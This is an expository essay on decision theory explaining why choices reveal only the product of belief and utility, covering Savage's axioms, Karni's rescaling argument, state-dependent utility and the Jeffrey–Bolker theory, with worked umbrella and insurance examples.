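# Why observed choices cannot separate beliefs from utilities, and what can

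## Why does one choice fit many combinations of belief and value?

Decision theory studies how people choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what each option will lead to. On its standard account, a choice depends on how likely the chooser thinks each possibility is and how much they care about what would happen in it. Economists, psychologists and designers of learning algorithms have often wanted to work backwards from what someone did to what that person believed and wanted. But a choice is one piece of evidence about two unknowns, so different combinations of belief and value can explain it. A woman who refuses to fly, for example, may think crashes are likely, or she may know they are very rare but dread them more than most people do.

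The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic vocabulary with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. A *state* is one complete way in which the facts outside the walker's control could turn out; here there are two, rain and no rain. An *outcome* is what the walker ends up with, such as being dry but encumbered. An *act* is an option, and for the theory it is just a list of outcomes, one for each state: leaving the umbrella at home means getting wet if it rains and walking free and dry if it does not. The walker's *belief*, or subjective probability, is a number for each state between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. It is the walker's own number and need not match the weather service's. *Utility* is a number for how much the walker values each outcome. *Subjective expected utility* is the rule that ranks acts by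 multiplying belief by utility in each state and adding up the results:

$$EU(f) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(f(s))$$

where *f*(*s*) is the outcome that act *f* gives in state *s*.

In the encyclopedia's example, rain has probability 0.6, and the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 10 for staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities change to 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the walker leaves it. The walker would also leave it with the original utilities if they believed the probability of rain was 0.4, because leaving it would then be worth 6 and taking it 5. Somebody who sees the walker go out without the umbrella cannot tell whether the belief or the utilities changed.

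### The umbrella with one unknown on each side

Utility has no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so the example can be simpler still. Put walking free and dry at 0 and let carrying the umbrella cost 1 unit. The only value left is *L*, the cost of getting wet, in the same units. (The encyclopedia's first set of utilities comes to *L* = 2, its second to *L* = 1.5.)

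If the walker believes that rain has probability *p*, leaving the umbrella means an average loss of *pL*, while taking it means a certain loss of 1. A walker who is indifferent between the two therefore reveals only that *pL* = 1. The walker may think that rain is unlikely but getting soaked would be awful (*p* = 0.1, *L* = 10), or that rain is as likely as not and getting soaked would be a moderate nuisance (*p* = 0.5, *L* = 2).

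Suppose an observer offers the walker umbrellas of every weight and notes which ones the walker will carry. The walker switches from taking the umbrella to leaving it where the burden reaches *pL*. These additional choices therefore let the observer learn *pL* as precisely as they like, but they do not reveal *p*.

### Identification

In econometrics, the branch of economics that deals with statistical inference, this is a failure of *identification*. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen uses of the term, explains identification by supposing that we know everything unlimited data of the available kind could teach. An unknown quantity is *point identified* if that knowledge leaves only one possible value for it, and *partially identified* if it rules out some values but leaves several. Two values that fit exactly the same unlimited data are *observationally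 equivalent*.

In the umbrella case, all pairs with *pL* = 1 are observationally equivalent. The product is point identified, but the belief alone is not identified at all, because every probability above zero fits with some *L*. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. An observer who is sure that getting wet is at most five times as bad as carrying the umbrella can conclude that *p* is at least 0.2. This is partial identification, and it may be enough for the observer's purpose.

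Lewbel stresses that identification comes logically before estimation, and the order matters here because two quite different kinds of ignorance are easy to run together. One is a shortage of observations. Nobody can infer anything from a choice that the person never faced, and any real record of choices is finite. But this problem has a cure. *Preference Identification* (2018) proves, under conditions on the person's preferences, that suitably selected estimates from finite sets of choices can come arbitrarily close to the person's utility function. (The selection matters. Without it, the estimated ranking of options converges on the true one, but the estimated utilities may not.)

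The ambiguity between belief and utility remains even when the analyst has observed the person's complete ranking of all possible acts, as Tsakas (2023) points out in *Belief identification by proxy*. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives a general proof that choices fix utility and probability only as a pair.

One way to measure the walker's belief is to offer her a bet. If she will pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar when it rains, her probability of rain is 0.1, provided a dollar matters as much to her in the rain as in the dry. For some events, it is hard to believe that a dollar matters equally whether or not they happen.

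Tsakas describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and may recover within the year. Money would mean more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 dollars if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she would lose 10,000 dollars if he recovers and gain a net 90,000 if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives recovery a probability of 0.9. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference implies a probability of 0.75. An analyst who assumed that a dollar is worth the same to her either way would therefore overestimate the probability she gives to his recovery.

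### What choice frequencies add

So far the walker has been perfectly consistent, with an exact switching point. Real people waver, and take the umbrella on some grey mornings and not on others that look just the same. The usual way to handle this is the *logit choice rule*, which machine learning researchers call softmax. Under this rule the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values:

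$$\ln \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = V(a) - V(b) = \sum_s p(s)\,\big[u(a(s)) - u(b(s))\big]$$

The second step holds when the values are subjective expected utilities. Under the rule, one unit of utility is the gap in value that makes the odds about 2.7 to 1.

Choice frequencies carry more information than a single choice because they show how far apart two options are in expected utility, as well as which one the person prefers. Suppose carrying the umbrella lowers utility by one of these units, and the walker takes it on 73 percent of grey mornings. The log odds are then about 1, so *pL* − 1 ≈ 1, and the observer can infer that *pL* ≈ 2 without having to observe the walker at the point of indifference.

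But the frequencies again determine only the product of *p* and *L*, so *p* = 0.2 with *L* = 10 fits as well as *p* = 0.5 with *L* = 4. Observing another thousand mornings would make the 73 percent estimate more precise, but it would not separate *p* from *L*. Adding the same amount to the value of both options would not change the frequencies either, so we can infer only the difference between the two values, not their levels. The rule also makes a substantial assumption about why the walker's choices vary. If she sometimes forgets the umbrella because she is late, applying the rule would lead us to conclude that she minds the rain less or thinks it less likely.

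### Exclusion restrictions

Separating beliefs from utilities requires something beyond the choices themselves, very often an *exclusion restriction*, which is the assumption that some variable affects one of the unknowns and not the other. The textbook case is supply and demand. Each observed price and quantity is a point where the two curves cross, and these points need not trace out either curve. Lewbel credits the economist Philip Wright with noticing this problem in 1915. What looked like a demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards because it was really a supply curve. Demand had shifted, and each new crossing point lay on the supply curve.

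To find the slope of a supply or demand curve, an economist looks for something that moves only the other curve. Buyers' income works if it affects how much people want to buy but doesn't directly affect how much producers want to sell. The economist can then use changes in income to estimate the slope of the supply curve, but would need a different variable to estimate the slope of the demand curve.

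We can apply this method to the umbrella example by waiting for a morning when rain is already pouring. The walker's *p* is now 1, so the heaviest umbrella she will still carry shows how much she minds getting wet. If she stops at a burden of 10 units, *L* is 10, and *p* must have been 0.1 on the grey morning when she was indifferent about the ordinary umbrella. This separates her belief from her values only if we assume that seeing the rain changed her belief but not how much she minds getting wet or carrying an umbrella.

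That assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose an umbrella is only half as much of a nuisance in the rain, because she is using it. Her behaviour in the downpour now implies that *L* is 5, in units of the nuisance on a dry day. On the grey morning, carrying the ordinary umbrella has a disutility of 0.5 if it rains and 1 if it does not, while leaving it behind has a disutility of 5 if it rains. Indifference requires 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 5*p*, so *p* is about 0.18. The inferred probability of rain has nearly doubled, although all her choices are the same as before.

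Tsakas acknowledges that his own proposal still requires the analyst to assume something that choices have not established. He compares the proposal to the economist's search for a variable that moves only one curve. If the analyst picks the variable well, the assumption becomes easier to defend.

### Why anyone needs the two apart

Some purposes don't require separating beliefs from utilities. An observer who only wants to predict which umbrellas the walker will carry on later grey mornings needs only *pL*, and some broader conclusions also hold whichever pair of belief and utility is the true one. According to Tsakas, early decision theorists mostly wanted to predict choices among acts and define subjective probability soundly, and the ambiguity did little harm to those aims.

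The difference between the two indifferent walkers from before starts to matter when their information changes. The first has *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 10, and the second has *p* = 0.5 and *L* = 2. If both hear and believe a forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain, *pL* rises from 1 to 8 for the first walker but only to 1.6 for the second, so the first will put up with an umbrella five times as burdensome as the second will. A coat that halved the harm of getting wet would not separate them, because it would lower *pL* from 1 to 0.5 for both, and they would still behave identically.

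A change in the rules can have the same effect, as an example from Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, makes clear. In the ultimatum game one player, the proposer, offers a split of a sum of money, and the other either accepts it or refuses, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski works out what six kinds of proposer would do, combining two utility functions with three beliefs about the chance that the other player accepts. For a sum of 12 dollars the best offers are these:

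| Believed chance of acceptance | Proposer values only own payoff | Proposer values the product of both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 to 1 as the offer goes from 0 to 6 dollars | 3 dollars | 6 dollars |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from 0 to 6 dollars | 6 dollars | 6 dollars |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from 0 to 12 dollars | 6 dollars | 8 dollars |

Four of the six proposers offer an even split, but two of those four care only about themselves. If the other player could not refuse, the selfish proposers would keep all 12 dollars, while the fair-minded ones would still give away 6. A researcher who had taken every even split as a sign of fairness would wrongly expect all four to give away 6 dollars in the new game.

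People also want to isolate beliefs so they can tell whether somebody is making a mistake. If it rains on half of all grey mornings, the walker with *p* = 0.1 is wrong about the weather and would do well to take the umbrella, while the walker with *p* = 0.5 has no such error to correct. The difference matters just as much for policy. A teenager who skips college may underestimate what a degree would earn, in which case information could help, or may know the figures and not much want the money.

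Manski's work on schooling shows how a false assumption about beliefs can lead an analyst to a false conclusion about values. Economists have made quite different assumptions about whether young people consider their own ability when they estimate the returns to more schooling. Suppose they do not, but the analyst assumes they do. The analyst will then think that the ablest expect higher returns. Seeing that this supposed difference does not make them more likely to enrol, the analyst may conclude that young people do not care about the returns to schooling at all.

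This ambiguity perhaps matters most when someone has to choose for another person. A doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient who once refused the same operation. If the patient refused because she thought it seldom worked, and the doctor has more accurate figures, respecting her values may mean operating. If she had the figures right but dreaded the life that would follow, it means not operating. Her recorded refusal fits both explanations, so a doctor who simply followed it might act on a mistake she would have wanted corrected.

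## How did Savage obtain unique probabilities, and why does Karni call them arbitrary?

Decision theorists usually trace the idea of measuring belief by bets to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who worked out a version in a 1926 essay, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who did so in the 1930s, and the statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the idea its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, they fit exactly one set of probabilities. This seems to contradict the umbrella example, in which choices revealed only a product of belief and utility. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the economist Edi Karni (2008) accepts Savage's mathematics but traces the uniqueness to a convention about utility. Without that convention, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same choices, and no choice can show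 that the convention is true.

### Bets before Savage

The terms on which people would bet on an event reveal how probable they think it is, according to de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*. The simplest version reads the probability straight off a price, as with the woman who would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar when it rains. But the price also depends on how she feels about risk. Suppose she has 100 dollars and her utility is the square root of her wealth, so that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. She thinks rain is as likely as not. For a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains, she will then pay at most 43.75 dollars, since

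$$\tfrac12\sqrt{156.25} + \tfrac12\sqrt{56.25} = \tfrac12(12.5 + 7.5) = 10 = \sqrt{100}$$

An observer who divided the price by the prize would estimate her belief at about 0.44 instead of 0.5. Baccelli (2017) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that de Finetti's method identifies beliefs only for risk-neutral people.

Ramsey had already found a way round this problem. He looked for a proposition that the person does not care about in itself, which he called *ethically neutral*. How a tossed coin lands will usually do. Take two outcomes, *x* and *y*, between which she is not indifferent. Offer her *x* on heads and *y* on tails, or the same the other way round. If she is indifferent between these two bets, her belief in heads, *b*, satisfies

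$$b\,u(x) + (1-b)\,u(y) = b\,u(y) + (1-b)\,u(x)$$

and since *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*) differ, *b* must be one half, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* show. The observer can now use the coin to measure utility. If she is indifferent between *z* for certain and a toss of the coin for *x* or *y*, the utility of *z* lies halfway between the other two. Once enough outcomes have utilities, her bets on other events give her beliefs about them, whatever her attitude to risk. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes the accompanying theorem as somewhat incomplete, but the method is clear enough.

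The equation also assumes that *x* is worth the same on heads as on tails. The woman's indifference would fit a belief of 1/3 in heads equally well if the difference between *x* and *y* mattered twice as much to her on heads. Baccelli makes this point in the 2019 paper and concludes that Ramsey's approach, just like Savage's, avoids the problem only by assumption. The alternative is far-fetched for a coin, but much less so for a bet on an illness or an election.

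### Savage's theorem

Savage wanted to do without known odds or neutral propositions. He uses only a person's ranking of acts, where an act can be any assignment of outcomes to states, however odd. The ranking must be complete, meaning that she can compare any two acts, and consistent, meaning that if she ranks *f* at least as high as *g* and *g* at least as high as *h*, she ranks *f* at least as high as *h*. Three of his other axioms matter here.

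The *sure-thing principle*, which Savage numbered P2, concerns two acts that have the same outcome whenever some event fails to happen. It requires that a person's choice between them not depend on what that shared outcome is. Suppose a walker prefers taking an umbrella to taking a raincoat in case it rains, and whichever she takes, she will go to the beach if it is dry. If the beach closes and she plans to visit a museum on a dry day instead, she should still prefer the umbrella. This principle makes it possible to speak of her preferences given rain, and to value an act by adding up separate contributions from the states.

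P3 requires that if she prefers one outcome to another outright, she also prefers it given any event that is not *null*. An event is null if she never cares what an act gives her when it happens. P3 is easy to violate. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, mention someone strolling in a park who prefers to carry an umbrella if it rains and prefers not to if it is sunny.

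P4 requires that a person's choice of which event to stake a prize on not depend on the prize. If she would rather win 100 dollars on rain than on a home victory in tonight's match, she should also prefer to win 25 dollars, or a holiday, on rain. Savage can then define "she thinks rain more likely than a home victory" as "she would rather stake a prize on rain".

To turn this ranking of events into numbers, Savage needs events as fine as he likes, so his theory has infinitely many states. Suppose she can split the possibilities into ten events on which she would equally gladly stake a prize. If she would rather stake the prize on rain than on any two of them together, but rather on any three of them than on rain, her probability of rain lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Finer divisions narrow the interval to a point. With these axioms and some technical conditions, Savage proved that there are a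 probability π and a utility function *u* such that she ranks act *f* at least as high as act *g* exactly when

$$\int_S u(f(s))\,d\pi(s) \;\ge\; \int_S u(g(s))\,d\pi(s)$$

The integral replaces the sum over states used when there are finitely many states. Savage also proved that the probability π is unique, and that the utility *u* is unique except for the choice of its zero and unit.

This is much more general than de Finetti's approach, because the person may have any attitude to risk. Baccelli adds that this attitude must be the same in every state, a restriction that rationality does not obviously require.

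### Adding known odds

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963), in *A Definition of Subjective Probability*, shortened the proof and needed only a finite number of states by letting the outcomes be lotteries. They distinguished horse races, where people must judge the chances for themselves, from roulette wheels, where everyone knows the chances. An act gives a roulette lottery in each state, for example an even chance of 100 dollars if it rains and 50 dollars for certain if it does not.

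Their central axiom, *independence*, requires that if she prefers *f* to *g*, she also prefers a 30 percent chance of *f* to a 30 percent chance of *g* when the remaining 70 percent gives the same thing in both cases. (The same holds for any other percentage above zero.) Together with ordering and continuity, this implies that she values an act by adding up one number for each state:

$$V(f) = \sum_s U_s(f(s))$$

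The probabilities for rain and dry weather come from one more axiom, monotonicity, which implies that she ranks lotteries the same way in every state that is not null. The functions *U<sub>s</sub>* for these states therefore can differ only in their zero and unit, so each equals a weight *w<sub>s</sub>* times a common utility function, plus a constant. Anscombe and Aumann divide the weights by their total and interpret the results as her probabilities. If the weights are 0.2 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75.

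The weight on rain measures how much a gain when it rains counts in her overall ranking of acts. It may be low because she thinks rain is unlikely, or because a gain would do her little good if it rained. Anscombe and Aumann assume that the weight reflects only how likely she thinks rain is.

### The rescaling proof

Karni starts from the probabilities π(*s*) and the utility *u* that Savage's theorem provides, and shows how freely the weights can be divided.

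1. Choose any positive number γ(*s*) for each state.
2. Multiply the probability of each state by its number, which gives π(*s*)γ(*s*).
3. Divide utility in that state by the same number, which gives *u*(*x*)/γ(*s*) for outcome *x*.
4. The new weights need not add up to 1, so divide each of them by their total, *G*.

When we compute the expected utility of any act *f* with the new probabilities and utilities, γ(*s*) cancels in every state:

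$$\sum_s \frac{\pi(s)\gamma(s)}{G}\cdot\frac{u(f(s))}{\gamma(s)} \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_s \pi(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Every act's value has changed by the same positive factor, 1/*G*, so the ranking of acts is exactly what it was. (With infinitely many states, the proof is the same with integrals and a bounded γ.)

The walker in the first umbrella example had a probability of 0.6 for rain and utilities of 0 (wet), 5 (carrying the umbrella) and 10 (free and dry), so taking the umbrella was worth 5 and leaving it 4. Let γ be 1 for rain and 6 for dry weather. Multiplying the probabilities by γ gives weights of 0.6 and 2.4, which add up to 3, so the new probabilities are 0.2 for rain and 0.8 for dry weather. Dividing the utilities by γ leaves carrying the umbrella worth 5 in the rain but only 5/6 in dry weather, and makes walking free and dry worth 10/6. Taking the umbrella is now worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 ×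 5/6 = 5/3, and leaving it 0.8 × 10/6 = 4/3, which are the old values divided by 3. A walker with these new probabilities and utilities thinks rain unlikely and, reasonably, finds an umbrella six times as valuable in the rain as in dry weather.

In Baccelli's version of the proof, the analyst first picks new probabilities and then adjusts the utilities. The new probabilities *q* can be any that are all above zero, including equal ones for every state. Multiplying the utility in each state by π(*s*)/*q*(*s*) then leaves every expected utility unchanged. The complete ranking does establish that she gives positive probability to every event that is not null.

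Savage's uniqueness claim is correct if we require the same utility function in every state, because only one π then fits. Karni objects that nothing in the axioms supports this requirement. It enters through *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. Savage treats an act that gives 100 dollars in every state as giving equal utility in every state, and Karni calls this a convention without choice-theoretic meaning. Even if a person has probabilistic beliefs and maximises expected utility, no choice could test whether Savage's π matches those beliefs.

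### What choices can test

P3 and P4 are about choices, so choices can refute them. But a person can satisfy both and still value outcomes differently in different states. The *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 book, introduced what became the standard example. A man's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. We want to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. But her death would utterly change his life, and might also change his use for money.

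Baccelli calls him Mr Smith and distinguishes four ways he might react to her death. In each case, the utility of *x* dollars is *x* if she survives.

| Mr Smith if his wife dies | Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | Probability he gives her death | Result of Savage's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | P4 fails, and his bets rank events inconsistently |
| Gives up worldly things | −*x* | 1/3 | P3 fails, and his bets rank an impossible event above her death |
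| Ceases to care about anything | A constant | 1/2 | All axioms hold, and her death gets probability 0 |
| Enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | 1/2 | All axioms hold, and her death gets probability 1/3 |

Karni and Schmeidler give a numerical example of a failure of P4 like that of the cautious husband. A person thinks he is equally likely to be alive or dead. His utility for money equals the amount if he is alive and its square root if he is dead. One event, with a probability of 1/20, can occur only if he lives, and another, with a probability of 1/3, only if he dies. For a prize of 100 dollars, he would rather bet on the less probable event, because 100/20 = 5 is more than √100/3 ≈ 3.3. For a prize of 25 dollars, he would choose the other, because 25/20 = 1.25 is less than √25/3 ≈ 1.7. An observer who tried both prizes would see his preference reverse, which P4 rules out.

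An observer would see no such sign in the choices of the husband who enjoys everything half as much if his wife dies. He always prefers more money to less, and he would bet on the same event whatever the prize. He chooses as if he had the same utility in both states and gave his wife's survival a probability of 2/3. In Tsakas's terms, his *preferences* are state-independent, because they satisfy P3 and P4, but his *utility* is not. State-independent preferences guarantee that some state-independent utility function fits his choices, but not that this function is his own. Tsakas thinks people often mistake satisfying P3 and P4 for a solution to the problem partly because the two terms are so similar.

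The insurance policy in Tsakas's own example works in the same way. Let *r* be the value to the wife of a dollar if her husband recovers, relative to its value if he stays paralysed, and *p* the probability she gives to his recovery. Her indifference to the policy means that

$$p \cdot 10{,}000\,r = (1-p)\cdot 90{,}000, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{9}{9+r}$$

If her utility is state-independent, *r* is 1 and *p* is 0.90, as before. If money is worth twice as much to her after his recovery, *p* is 9/11, or about 0.82. If it is worth nine times as much, *p* is 0.5. Karni's rescaling also turns 0.90 into 0.82 when the factor on recovery is 1/2. Halving 0.90 gives 0.45, the 0.10 for paralysis is unchanged, and 0.45 divided by the new total of 0.55 is about 0.82. P3 and P4 hold for any *r* because she prefers more money and is risk-neutral in both states.

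If her utility had a different shape in each state, more bets would reveal the difference. Tsakas gives a variant in which she is risk-seeking when her husband is healthy, with a utility equal to the square of the money, and risk-neutral when he is not. No single utility function can fit both states. So the axioms have empirical content, but they do not constrain *r*.

### A probability that depends on the currency

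The difficulty extends beyond states that people have strong feelings about, such as illness and death. In an example from *State-Dependent Utilities*, by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990), the value of money differs between states for an ordinary commercial reason.

Baccelli restates it with two currencies, dollars and crowns. A crown will be worth one dollar if event *E* occurs and two dollars if it does not. A trader who is risk-neutral in dollars is indifferent between 100 dollars if *E* occurs and 100 dollars if it does not. If we treat dollars as equally valuable in both states, Savage's method gives *E* a probability of 1/2. When the same trader bets in crowns, she is indifferent between 200 crowns if *E* occurs and 100 crowns if it does not, because each is worth 200 dollars. If we instead treat crowns as equally valuable in both states, then 200*p* = 100(1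 − *p*), and the probability of *E* is 1/3.

She hasn't changed her mind, and both sets of bets satisfy the axioms. An act that gives a constant number of dollars gives a varying number of crowns, so at most one of the constant-dollar and constant-crown acts can be constant in utility. An observer might choose between the currencies by finding out which one she will spend. If she lives where shops price everything in crowns and those prices won't change, it seems right to use crowns. This is sensible, but it relies on a fact about what money can buy in each state, which isn't part of her ranking of the bets.

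### Describing the outcomes more fully

Savage replied to Aumann that an outcome should include everything the person cares about. Mr Smith gets either 50 dollars with his wife alive or 50 dollars with his wife dead. These are different outcomes, so it isn't odd for them to have different utilities. When outcomes are described this way, his utility no longer depends on the state, because the outcome already includes whether his wife is alive.

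Savage's acts include every assignment of outcomes to states, so under the redescription they include one that gives Mr Smith 50 dollars and a successful operation even when the operation fails. Baccelli objects that the new set contains infinitely many such impossible acts. The theorem depends on how Mr Smith ranks them, but nobody can offer them to him, so his choices cannot reveal that ranking. If we drop the impossible acts, no outcome occurs in both states, and we can rescale the utilities in each state as freely as before.

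Baccelli also objects that if the description of an outcome always includes the state, state-dependent utility is ruled out from the start, and P3 and P4 can no longer fail. Savage presented them as postulates that a person's preferences may violate, as the cautious husband's do. Insurance economists also routinely assume that the value of money depends on health, so a theory that cannot express this is of little use to them.

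Savage doesn't seem to have been fully satisfied with his answer. Tsakas quotes him as writing to Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Treating the probabilities as a convention

Another response is to admit that the probabilities are conventional but deny that this matters. All the rescaled pairs imply the same choices, so an economist who wants to predict choices can use whichever pair is simplest, and a single utility function for all states is simple.

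The defence holds even when the person learns something. Karni and Schmeidler note that if two analysts start from different rescaled probabilities and both update them by Bayes' rule, they will arrive at different new probabilities but predict the same choices. Return to the two walkers who gave rain probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and suppose both hear a forecast that is four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. The odds of rain go from 1.5 to 6 for one walker and from 0.25 to 1 for the other, so their probabilities are now 6/7 and 1/2. For both of them, taking the umbrella is now worth 3.5 times as much as leaving it. (The forecast in the previous section could separate two walkers because both adopted the forecaster's 80 percent as their own probability.)

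An economist who cares only about prediction could go further and give up separating beliefs from utilities. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that Savage's axioms without P4 correspond to a model with a separate value function for each state. Each value is the product of a belief and a utility, and the model can be used without separating the two. An economist who replies this way is more candid, because they don't claim to have measured belief.

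But some ordinary results in economics make no sense without probabilities. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1965 that every risk-averse investor will put something into a risky asset if its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. If we can choose any positive probabilities, we can give the risky asset almost any expected return. Karni and Schmeidler therefore propose their own convention, which scales utility so that an extra dollar, starting from the person's present wealth, is worth one unit in every state. Arrow's result holds with the probabilities this produces.

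However, these probabilities change when the person gets richer. For the man who gives life and death equal chances and values money by its square root if he dies, Karni and Schmeidler's convention gives a probability of death of about 0.09 if he has 25 dollars and about 0.05 if he has 100. Yet he has learned nothing and believes the probability is 0.5 in both cases. Karni and Schmeidler say that their probabilities need not represent anyone's beliefs, which is fine for stating Arrow's theorem.

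The appeal to prediction also fails to help anyone who wants to know what a person actually believes. In Baccelli's telling, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have the operation. If he thinks her chances of survival are even but would enjoy life half as much without her, the probability of survival inferred from his bets will be 2/3. That figure predicts his bets perfectly, but it isn't the opinion she wants. The defence has limits even for prediction. Karni cites work in which an insurer that is wrong about a customer's probabilities offers a bad contract once new information arrives.

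Baccelli also rejects the appeal to simplicity, calling the assumption behind it "a metaphysical commitment of sorts". Simplifying assumptions are usually acceptable as approximations to the facts, and one can check how good the approximation is. Here the simple account and its rivals fit every possible choice equally well, so no such check is possible.

### Is there a belief apart from the choices?

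Someone might reply that Mrs Smith is asking for something that doesn't exist. On this view, saying that a man gives an event a probability of 1/2 only means that his choices fit a certain formula. There is no further fact about his belief that the formula could misrepresent.

The view is simpler than its rivals and suits economists' insistence on observable evidence. But the rescaling proof raises a problem for it, because it shows that infinitely many formulas fit equally well. Switching between these formulas can change which of two events is more likely, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two days is warmer. For the walker with the umbrella, one pair puts the probability of rain at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.2. Anyone who thinks that belief is nothing more than the representation must either explain why one representation is privileged or accept that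 there is no fact about whether she thinks it will probably rain.

Lyle Zynda raised a related problem in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). He left utility alone and changed the rule that combines it with belief. Replace each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1, so that belief runs from 1 to 10. These numbers are not probabilities. An event with probability 0.1 and its complement get 1.9 and 9.1, which add up to 11, while certainty gets only 10. If a person values an act by subtracting 1 from her belief in each state, multiplying by utility and adding the results, she gets 9 times the act's expected utility and so makes the same choices. Satisfying the axioms therefore does not show that her degrees of belief are probabilities, unless we have some other reason to suppose that she maximises expected utility. Karni's rescaling shows that, even if she does, her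 choices do not determine a unique set of probabilities.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, argued that belief does not consist in preference. They imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all things. He may still be confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest, though he has no interest in betting on it. If belief were a pattern of preference, he could have no beliefs. The husband in Baccelli's example, who would stop caring about anything if his wife died, poses the same problem for one event, her death. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that degree of belief is a basic concept, which we can study through its connections with choice and many other things without defining it in terms of them.

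The monk is an extreme case, and a defender of Savage could say that the theory isn't about people without preferences. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, raised difficulties that apply to everyone. Real people violate the axioms, so we can't use the theorem to determine their degrees of belief. A theorist can define "degree of belief" as the number the theorem yields, but then needs a separate argument that this number is what we ordinarily mean by confidence, or that it has any bearing on how people ought to choose.

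These arguments seem to identify different faults, but they all imply that we can't show that a person holds a probability just by showing that it fits her choices. None of them provides another way to find out what she does believe. Karni takes beliefs to be measurable features of a person's mind, and looks for richer choices that would reveal them.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), built a theory without constant acts, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. Jeffrey used propositions in place of separate acts, states and outcomes. A person ranks propositions by how much they would welcome the news that each is true. The *desirability* of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. "It rains and I win 100 dollars" and "it is dry and I win 100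 dollars" are different propositions, and the theory allows them to differ in desirability.

In exchange, Jeffrey gave up Savage's claim to a unique probability. Measure desirability, *d*, from the value of learning nothing, which we set at 0. If *P* and *d* fit a person's ranking, then so do

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(1 + c\,d(X)\big), \qquad d'(X) = \frac{d(X)}{1 + c\,d(X)}$$

for any number *c* that keeps 1 + *c d*(*X*) positive for every proposition. Suppose rain and dry weather have probabilities of 1/2 each and desirabilities of −1 and 1, and nothing is as bad as −2. With *c* = 0.5, the probabilities become 1/4 and 3/4, and the desirabilities become −2 and 2/3. Probability times desirability is −1/2 for rain and 1/2 for dry weather in both versions. As with the umbrella, it is the product that stays fixed.

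This leaves much less freedom than Karni's proof does. Rescaling allows a separate factor for every state, so with a hundred states an analyst can choose 99 of the probabilities almost at will. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the analyst can choose only the number *c*, apart from the zero and unit of desirability. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, *c* must be 0 and the probabilities are unique, but it is hard to say whether anyone's desires are unlimited in both directions.

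The theory achieves this because the person also ranks things she could never choose between. She compares the news that it will rain with the news that it will stay dry, and Mr Smith compares his wife's recovery with her death. He can tell us how he ranks the two, but no bet we offer him lets him decide which happens. Baccelli therefore places Jeffrey in an introspective tradition of decision theory, separate from the attempt to infer belief from observed choices.

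## Can a wider set of choices reveal beliefs when the outcome itself matters?

Karni's rescaling works as long as a person's bets are all we can see. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an early version of Tsakas's work, concludes that only additional data can show whether a state-independent utility function is the person's own. Decision theorists have suggested getting such data by asking people to imagine different probabilities, using their power to affect what happens, or introducing new information or a second uncertain event.

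### Choosing under stipulated probabilities

Mr Smith, in the earlier example, would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died, so his bets suggest that he gives her death a probability of 1/3 when he really gives it 1/2.

Suppose we ask him which bets he would choose if the probability of her death were 0.8. A dollar paid if she dies would then have a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a dollar paid if she survives would have a weight of 0.2, so he would value the first twice as much. If money were equally useful to him either way, he would value the first four times as much. We can infer that a dollar is half as useful to him if she dies. Correcting his actual bets for this recovers his belief that the odds are even.

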